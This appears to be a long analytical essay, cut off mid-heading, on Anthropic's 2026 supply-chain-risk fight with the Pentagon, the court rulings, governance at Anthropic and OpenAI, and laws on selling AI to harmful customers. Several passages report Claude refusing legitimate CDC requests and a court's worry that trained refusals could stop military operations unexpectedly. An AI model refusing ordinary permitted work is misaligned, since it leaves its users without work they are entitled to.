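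On December 7 OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the lawsuits over the shooting. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company argued that it doesn't have the duty to warn that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The refusals may have denied her some information, but they didn't alert anyone who could intervene. If enough of them came before the June ban, the number alone might have been a reason to investigate further.

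Reporting a private user to the police makes sense because the police have authority over that person. If the customer is a police force or an army, the developer would have to report it to a court, an inspector general or a legislature instead. The published parts of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon don't provide for a report to any of them.

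## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the military's internal AI platform. The Pentagon already used Claude through other companies' products, under a usage policy that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It now wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to drop those two prohibitions. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of the two resulting lawsuits, set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

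From December to early March, Dario Amodei exchanged draft terms by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet run a lethal weapon reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he mainly argued that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address". Better models would weaken the objection to weapons but make mass surveillance easier. Amodei also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

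### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. This second threat is hard to reconcile with the first, which implies that Claude is too risky to use.

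On February 26 Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's terms. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

President Trump responded on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the Army from buying Claude for its accountants. OpenAI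 reached its own agreement for classified networks the same day.

Civilian agencies obeyed quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week.

The Pentagon wrote its justification afterwards, in a four-page memo that Michael completed on Monday, March 2. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On the morning of March 4, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates that order to March 5. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit, the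 federal appeals court that heard the other case, dates it to March 6. Either date put the deadline in early September, and that month the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth used two laws that let officials exclude a technology supplier. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it worried that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The 2018 law is similar but has broader wording.

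| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage information technology, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| What the official must find | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
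| Notice | To committees of Congress | To the supplier, with a chance to respond; the official may delay this in an urgent case |
| Where a supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Won in August 2026 | Lost in September 2026 |

Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review decisions under § 4713, so Anthropic had to split its challenge. On March 9 it filed a petition there against the § 4713 designation and sued in San Francisco over the § 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on dealing with the company.

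### Judge Lin's injunction and judgment

On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked all three measures before her. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and she left it free to switch suppliers by lawful means.

The § 4713 designation stayed in force because the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend it. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of lawsuits, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. Contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere, and civilian agencies could keep using it, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

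In her final judgment of August 27, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the measures, and the government then had to show that it would have acted the same way without them. Much of the evidence came from officials themselves. Hegseth had complained of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years and given the company a Top Secret facility clearance. Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

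The evidence on motive is less one-sided than this suggests. In the same memo, Michael first blamed Anthropic's insistence on terms stricter than the law, and Hegseth objected to a "veto" as well as to rhetoric. No supplier is known to have refused the same terms quietly, so nobody can check whether the Pentagon would have treated a quieter supplier more gently. The government also told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever its contract said. If that was the real worry, Anthropic signing on February 27 would not have removed it, yet Hegseth had been ready to drop the designation if the company signed.

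Lin's order also addresses Michael's warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed, and the government did not dispute, that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. It also cannot read the Pentagon's prompts. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before anyone uses it. Michael repeated his warning in a court declaration on March 17 but dropped it a week later, and the government argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

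Lin held that the government should have told Anthropic about such concerns before acting on them, because the company could easily have corrected the mistake. She also read § 3252 as a law against covert sabotage, which doesn't cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She found that Hegseth had also failed to follow the law's procedures. He never explained which less intrusive measures he had considered, and he relied on a risk assessment by Michael, who was negotiating the contract, although Pentagon rules assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic.

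Lin ruled against Anthropic on some of its claims. She rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she dismissed claims against several agencies that had done nothing or had taken only interim steps.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority opinion, written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk.

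They gave three main reasons. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude not to do certain things. That training had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail.

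The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. In their view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI. They thought the Pentagon had given the company prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

The D.C. Circuit and Lin disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently. An American company with no wish to harm the military fits more easily under "any person" than under "an adversary". The courts also reviewed different measures. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott, which officials had announced in openly punitive language, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. Even so, the courts relied on much the same events and drew opposite conclusions about why Hegseth acted.

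Lin focused mainly on whether Anthropic might sabotage its model, while the majority focused on whether the model might refuse an order. Proof that Anthropic cannot switch Claude off doesn't resolve the second concern, because Claude keeps its trained refusals wherever it is deployed.

The incidents behind that concern look fairly minor in Lin's account. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, found that Claude refused some of its requests. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Michael said that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in the military operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

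The majority's reasoning could also apply to Anthropic's competitors. All leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. OpenAI says it runs its own filters on the Pentagon's requests, which would let it interrupt an operation more easily than Anthropic could. If the possibility of a refusal is enough to justify exclusion, a defence secretary could exclude almost any AI developer he had fallen out with. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) of the uncertainty this creates for contractors.

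Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to Clearinghouse. She had already sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, while Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticises the majority's reading of the law. He objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, when Congress's own words point to different threats.

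### The petition to the full court

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's and with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit decisions.

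By November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour. Three reversals are thin evidence unless one also knows how many similar petitions the court rejected. In the meantime, Anthropic remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain.

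### A supplier's veto and a buyer's punishment

Suppose a warship uses an AI model to decide which incoming missiles to shoot down, because nobody has time to approve each shot. Anthropic and the Navy could reasonably disagree about whether this is a fully autonomous weapon. If Anthropic's interpretation prevails, the captain needs to know that before the missiles arrive. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Lin saw this as an offer of flexibility, but it understandably alarmed a military planner.

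The Pentagon also has a democratic argument, which is that voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a defence secretary's budget, but neither can replace Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" he thinks arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the Pentagon has denied wanting to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or to use weapons without human involvement. If that is true, it was objecting to who would decide the doubtful cases.

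Anthropic can answer that a manufacturer ought to say what its product isn't safe for. A company that makes helicopter engines may refuse to certify them for conditions in which they might fail, without being accused of claiming a veto over the Army. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "edge cases, and failure modes". This argument supports the limit on weapons better than the limit on surveillance. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but its main objection to surveillance was political and would apply even if the model worked perfectly.

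Anthropic also argues that a buyer who dislikes the terms may go elsewhere but may not use state power to punish the seller. Both sides accept that the buyer may go elsewhere. Anthropic offered to help with the move, and Thayer agrees that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. The Pentagon's concern about unreliable weapons is a good reason to remove Claude from military systems, including those that contractors run. It doesn't explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why Hegseth tried to forbid contractors from buying it for unrelated work.

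### What the dispute cost

Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", including 50–100% of what it earned from defence contractors and other customers connected with the Pentagon. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

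These are Anthropic's own figures, and the billions are a forecast of its losses if no court intervened, though Reuters reports that Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had blocked the measures, but that timing suggests her injunction prevented much of the damage. Anthropic may still lose customers whom the surviving designation doesn't legally cover. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

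While fighting a war, the military had to replace a model it relied on. It had used Claude in various operations since 2024, as the D.C. Circuit noted in its April order (reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The Iran campaign began the day after Trump's order, while Claude was still running in Maven. Commanders reportedly depended on Claude so heavily that officials were ready to compel Anthropic to keep supplying it. Trade associations told Lin that contractors were having to rebuild products for the government. There is no public estimate of what the switch cost or of how well the replacements work compared with Claude.

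Using a supposedly dangerous product for another six months weakens the claim that it was an urgent threat, though removing it from a working system overnight could have been more dangerous than keeping it. The government also kept seeking new work from Anthropic, which is harder to explain. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began using the company's Mythos model in April.

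### Who had the power

Anthropic's red lines gave it very little control over what the military did with Claude. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the system could not block anything. The company depended on the Pentagon to keep its promise and would probably have learned of a breach only from a leak or from one of the contractors. Its leverage came from being able to refuse new terms and leave the Pentagon to find another model. It had some leverage in early March, when Michael was still trying to reach a deal after the designation, but less by May, when the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight other companies.

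The government could cost Anthropic far more than the value of the contract. The 2025 award was worth at most $100 million a year, while the threatened losses came to at least $2 billion in 2026 alone, or at least 20 times as much. The risk of retaliation changes the earlier example of a developer that turns down a $200 million contract when a rival is 90% likely to take the work. Without retaliation, the developer would refuse if it expected the use to do more than $2 billion of harm. With a 50% chance of retaliation that would cost it another $2 billion, its expected loss from refusing rises to $1.2 billion, and it would refuse only if it expected more than $12 billion of harm.

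The courts reduced the harm Anthropic suffered for refusing, but didn't eliminate it. A company with less cash or fewer customers might not have survived the 27 days before Judge Lin blocked the broadest measures. Anthropic also had the money for two lawsuits, the support of dozens of former officials and judges, and a surge of new users. A start-up that earned most of its revenue from defence contractors would have had none of these advantages, and could have lost its business before a judge heard the case.

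No public evidence shows that the Pentagon planned to cross Anthropic's red lines, so the dispute doesn't establish that they prevented any harm. It is also unclear how much fear of similar treatment influenced other developers. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" within hours of Trump's order, but it had already been negotiating for days and may have been content with the terms. The drafts that OpenAI, Google and the other suppliers exchanged with the Pentagon would be better evidence, particularly if the suppliers asked for fewer limits after February 27 than before.

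## What boards, staff and shareholders can change

Dario Amodei personally negotiated with the Pentagon and announced Anthropic's refusal. Another chief executive might have signed. Directors, employees and shareholders can all put pressure on a chief executive, but very few of them can approve or cancel a particular contract.

### What a benefit corporation has to weigh

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a public purpose written into their charters. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, says the company's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

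Both companies are organised under Delaware law, which doesn't set how much weight directors must give each interest. Suppose a government offers $200 million for a system that would track people's movements. The directors may refuse because of the harm to the people tracked, or accept because they think the system would prevent attacks and the profit would pay for safety research. Either decision is lawful if the directors informed themselves, had no personal stake in it and chose something a sensible person could approve.

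The people tracked can't use the charter to sue over the decision, because directors owe them no legal duty. Shareholders can sue, but in a listed company they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. That $2 million buys about 24,100 shares at the $83 each that Anthropic (2026) charged in its public offering. Many investment funds could afford that, but they would still have to persuade a judge that the directors had not balanced the interests at all, or had balanced them in bad faith.

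An ordinary company, like a benefit corporation, may turn away most customers, since courts seldom second-guess business decisions. Being a benefit corporation matters more when somebody offers to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis cites Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. He argues that the price was so high that the directors' duty to shareholders obliged them to sell, even if they distrusted Musk. Directors of a benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

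Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the outlet that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic arguably faced such a test in February 2026, when its refusal put billions of dollars of revenue at risk. But Anthropic was private then, so its directors did not have to explain a falling share price to the public.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic completed its public offering on November 20, 2026. It has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one of them.

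| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
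| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people without a financial interest in the company would choose most of its board. One of the trust's five seats is vacant. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the four trustees: Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. They serve renewable one-year terms and appoint their own successors.

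The trustees don't vote on contracts. If they objected to a surveillance deal, they could ask the directors they had elected to stop it and, if that failed, replace those directors. The new directors could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive. These steps might change a policy that lasted for years, but Hegseth gave Anthropic only three days to answer his ultimatum. The trust is not known to have stopped or altered any deal.

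The trust also may not always hold the board majority it has the right to elect. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026, but in early October had filled only three of those seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and that the company's charter let the chief executive break a tie. If the board had split along those lines over a customer, the decision would have fallen to Amodei, the chief executive.

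The founders control the general vote, which elects the other three directors. If every public shareholder backed a proposal to publish Anthropic's government contracts and the founders opposed it, the proposal would lose by 50.1% to 49.9%. If a majority of the founders couldn't agree on how to vote, their votes would be divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, and the proposal would pass. The arrangement ends once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days.

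The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cites two people familiar with the plan, who said it was meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. Some investors were already complaining that Amodei didn't listen to them about the Pentagon, and now they can't outvote him and his co-founders. This protects the founders equally whether they refuse the work, as in February, or decide to take it.

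In that case the trust would be the main formal obstacle, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He also thinks the trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, calls the trust and the board weak, opaque and influenced by investors, and argues that fundraising and competition drive Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safety procedures do. The Pentagon dispute is evidence against the claim about investors, because several of them wanted a compromise. It doesn't show that the trust is strong, since Amodei and the trustees may have wanted the same thing.

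Business partners have another kind of influence, through their contracts. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, before a small dilution, but none of those shares carry votes on general matters. Both companies also sell Anthropic computing power and resell its models. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts give them rights their shares don't, but that this doesn't show any supplier has used those rights to press Anthropic.

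Revenue targets can make a small contract very important. In a hypothetical example, an investor will release $10 billion only if a developer's annual revenue reaches $70 billion, and the developer expects $70.05 billion, including $100 million from one customer. Turning down that customer would bring revenue below the target and put the $10 billion at risk. If expected revenue were well above or well below the target, turning down the customer would cost the developer only the contract.

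Anthropic is not obviously in such a tight position. It took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and $100 million a year is about 0.15% of its revenue at that rate. It also expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and an accompanying private share sale. But it has promised to pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30, mostly for computing, which is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company can easily afford to refuse one customer, but it would find it much harder to refuse a whole category of customers whose revenue its spending plans depend on.

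### What Anthropic tells investors about refusals

Anthropic describes its refusal mainly as a business risk. In its IPO filing, it warns that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also expects that some customers may delay or forgo purchases, or ask for extra contract protections. More broadly, it warns that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

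The warnings in Anthropic's filing make it a little safer legally for the company to refuse a powerful customer, because an investor who bought shares after reading them would struggle to argue in court that it had hidden the cost. But the warnings don't commit Anthropic to keep refusing customers. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to look like as normal a company as possible. If he is right, the filing is a poor guide to what Anthropic would do, and new shareholders may be surprised when it next refuses a large customer.

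### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a charity, so it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California to accept its plan to become a more conventional company. They accepted it in October 2025, with conditions. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the business, slightly less than Microsoft's share. More importantly, it kept the sole power to appoint and remove the business's directors.

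The attorneys general also required directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. This is stricter than the ordinary rule for a benefit corporation, under which directors must balance the two. How much it affects deals depends on what counts as a safety matter. Directors would have to disregard the fee for a contract to track protesters if that contract counts, but could consider the fee if the term covers only dangers such as a model that helps build biological weapons.

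The Foundation's safety committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can stop it from releasing a model, even one that meets the company's own standards. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on the business's board, although most of the Foundation's other directors do. The committee has no stated power to reject a customer. But if a customer wanted a special model, such as the "Mission Models" with minimal refusal rates that the Pentagon asked for, the committee might affect the deal by objecting to the model's release.

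OpenAI also had to promise the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance. Because the attorneys general are outside the company, they can insist on the conditions when its directors would rather ignore them. Neither the Foundation nor the attorneys general are known to have blocked a contract. OpenAI agreed to the Pentagon's terms four months after it accepted these conditions.

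The directors of OpenAI's charity had full legal power when they dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. They reinstated him within five days, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft. The dispute was not about a customer, but a board that wanted to cancel a major contract against the wishes of the chief executive, the staff and the largest investor would face the same problem.

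### Review before a sale

A committee that examines each sensitive customer before the company signs a contract could do more than a board that meets a few times a year. Microsoft has come closest to this by requiring employees to refer a proposed use of AI for special review if it could affect somebody's legal rights or opportunities, cause injury or threaten human rights.

A company can review each use of a product separately, as Microsoft did with facial recognition. In 2019 Brad Smith said it had refused to supply the technology to a Californian police agency that wanted to scan the face of anyone its officers stopped. Microsoft had concluded that the software would wrongly single out women and minorities more often, because its training pictures were mostly of white men. It did agree to supply the technology to an American prison, where it expected fewer errors and a benefit to safety.

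Google set up review committees after it published its AI principles in 2018. Reuters reported in 2021 that one committee had rejected a financial firm's proposal to use AI to decide whom to lend to, because the system might repeat past discrimination. That deal differed from most of those that worry critics today because it was commercial, the harm was familiar, and refusing it did not anger a government.

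Reviews have achieved less with large government contracts. Google signed the Project Nimbus contract with Israel in 2021 even though its own advisers had warned that its services could contribute to human rights violations, including in the West Bank, according to documents that *The New York Times* described in 2024. Microsoft had a review process throughout its dealings with the Israeli military, but in 2026 it still had to promise better checks on national security contracts. At both companies, people could raise concerns, but executives with revenue to protect made the decision.

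OpenAI requires "review and approval" for national security uses, and Anthropic decides whether to loosen its terms for particular government agencies. Neither company's public policy names a separate body that makes these decisions or explains whether such a body can overrule the sales staff. OpenAI's 2026 safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and new staged reviews govern whether a model may move from research to staff use and then to release, but a model can pass all of them and still go to a customer who wants it for surveillance.

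Outsiders could judge an approval body better if the company published, without naming customers, how many sensitive deals the body reviewed, how many it rejected or changed, and how often executives overruled it.

### What staff have stopped

Google's employees won the clearest victory. In 2017 the company began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. By spring 2018 thousands of employees had signed a letter asking Google to leave the project and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. On June 1 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

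The protest changed what Google did, but the Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers, including Palantir. In October 2018 Google gave up its bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new principles, but four years later it won a share of the replacement contract. By February 2025 it had also dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance.

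Employees have leverage because they are expensive to replace. If each departure costs a developer $2 million in recruitment and delay, 40 departures would eliminate an $80 million profit on a $200 million contract. Threatening to leave works best early on, when the contract is small and the company hasn't yet organised its business around the customer. In 2018 few firms had researchers as good as Google's, and its Maven contract brought in very little compared with advertising.

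Microsoft employees had less success in 2019, when a group of them asked the company to cancel a $480 million contract to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. Many employees presumably agreed with him, but people who would be proud to work on defence have no reason to sign a petition against it, so a petition leaves out their views.

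Protesters at both companies have also lost their jobs. In April 2024 Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and California over Project Nimbus. Google fired 28 people within days and more soon afterwards, saying they had disrupted work and blocked colleagues. The contract continued. Microsoft dismissed two employees in October 2024 after a vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza. In August 2025 it fired four more over protests that included a sit-in in Brad Smith's office.

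Four weeks after those dismissals, Microsoft disabled services for an Israeli military unit. It was responding to The Guardian's reporting, not to the sit-in. Some of that reporting came from leaked Microsoft documents and people inside the company, so staff seem to have achieved more by supplying information than by occupying an office. Those who supplied it also took a greater legal risk, and how far whistleblower laws protect them depends on what they disclose and to whom.

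Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed the 2026 open letter supporting the limits that Anthropic had refused to drop. The letter was unusual because its signers worked for competing companies. If workers at only one company object, executives can reply that a rival will take the contract. A joint letter weakens that reply because the rival's employees are objecting too. Employees who sign a public letter also face much less antitrust risk than companies that agree on which customers to refuse.

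The letter's results were mixed. OpenAI amended its agreement within days, but it was also losing users, so the letter was at most one cause. The employees lost on the main question, because Google agreed in April to sell its models for classified use under "all lawful" terms. If the reported "should not" wording is accurate, they also didn't get a ban that the company could clearly enforce.

Staff may also lose leverage as AI takes over more of their work. Nolan quotes Anthropic's statement to investors that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research. Engineers' threats to leave carry less weight when a developer depends less on them. Employees who own shares have a more immediate reason to stay quiet, because a public dispute with a large customer could reduce the value of their shares.

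### What shareholders can vote on

Shareholders rarely propose that a company cancel a contract. American rules let companies exclude many proposals about ordinary business, which normally includes the choice of customers, unless the proposal raises a significant social issue. Activists therefore tend to ask for a report on human rights risks. Most proposals are also advisory, so directors may ignore them even if they pass.

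The wording of a proposal can greatly affect how many shareholders support it. At Amazon's 2019 annual meeting, shareholders voted on two proposals about Rekognition, the company's facial recognition service. A proposal to stop selling it to governments unless the board found that it didn't threaten civil rights won 2.4% of the vote. The other, for an independent study of its risks, won 27.5%. Many investors evidently wanted to know more about the risks without giving up the revenue.

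Amazon stopped selling the service to American police forces for their own use in June 2020, at first for a year. It acted during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, not because of a shareholder vote. Still, the earlier shareholder proposals had presented the arguments to directors and large funds a year before the company needed a policy quickly.

In December 2025, ten weeks after Microsoft cut off the Israeli unit, its shareholders voted on a proposal for a report on the risks of operating in countries with serious human rights problems. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of Microsoft's largest investors, had announced that it would support the proposal. The board opposed it, and it failed. Microsoft has no controlling founder, so its other shareholders could have passed the proposal despite the board's opposition. But they include large index funds, which seldom vote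 against management on such questions.

Outside shareholders at Alphabet, Google's parent company, can't outvote Larry Page and Sergey Brin, whose shares carry ten votes each and together give them about 51% of the total. The overall result of a vote can therefore understate support among other shareholders. If a proposal for a report on military uses of AI won 15% of all votes, and the two founders had voted against it, about 31% of the remaining votes would have been in favour (15 ÷ 49). Directors who cared about other investors' views would notice that level of support, but they could keep their jobs without acting on it.

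Anthropic's public shareholders are now in nearly the same position. The company told them in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. They can sell their shares, which would lower the price and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money or pay staff in stock. But investors can sell because a company accepted a harmful contract or because it refused a profitable one, and a lower share price doesn't show which.

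## What laws require of developers and their customers

Directors, employees and shareholders can persuade one company to refuse a customer, but its competitors can still accept. A law can bind every supplier, but few laws directly address the sale of a model to someone who may do harm with it. Some laws restrict who may buy a model or ban particular uses, while others require developers to publish information or determine who pays after someone is hurt. The table shows the laws as of early December 2026.

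| Rule | Status | Whom it binds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls on models | Power in force; the order against Anthropic ended on June 30 | Any developer that receives an order | Harm done by American customers |
| US "voluntary framework" for new models | In use, but unpublished | Formally, nobody | Unknown |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | In force since February 2025 | Developers and customers | Military, defence and national security uses |
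| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Main duties start in December 2027 | Developers, integrators and customers | The same |
| Directive 3000.09 | In force | The Pentagon | Software that only proposes targets |
| Senate committee's rules on military AI | Proposed | The Pentagon | AI help with nuclear targeting |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Proposed | Contractors with large Pentagon AI deals | What the Pentagon does with the AI |
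| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large frontier developers | Choice of customers |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Start in January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Choice of customers |
| EU product liability directive | Covers products sold after December 9, 2026 | Makers of products, including software | Wrongful arrest, discrimination, loss of privacy |
| EU corporate due diligence directive | Applies from July 2029 | Very large companies | How customers use a product |

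### Who may buy

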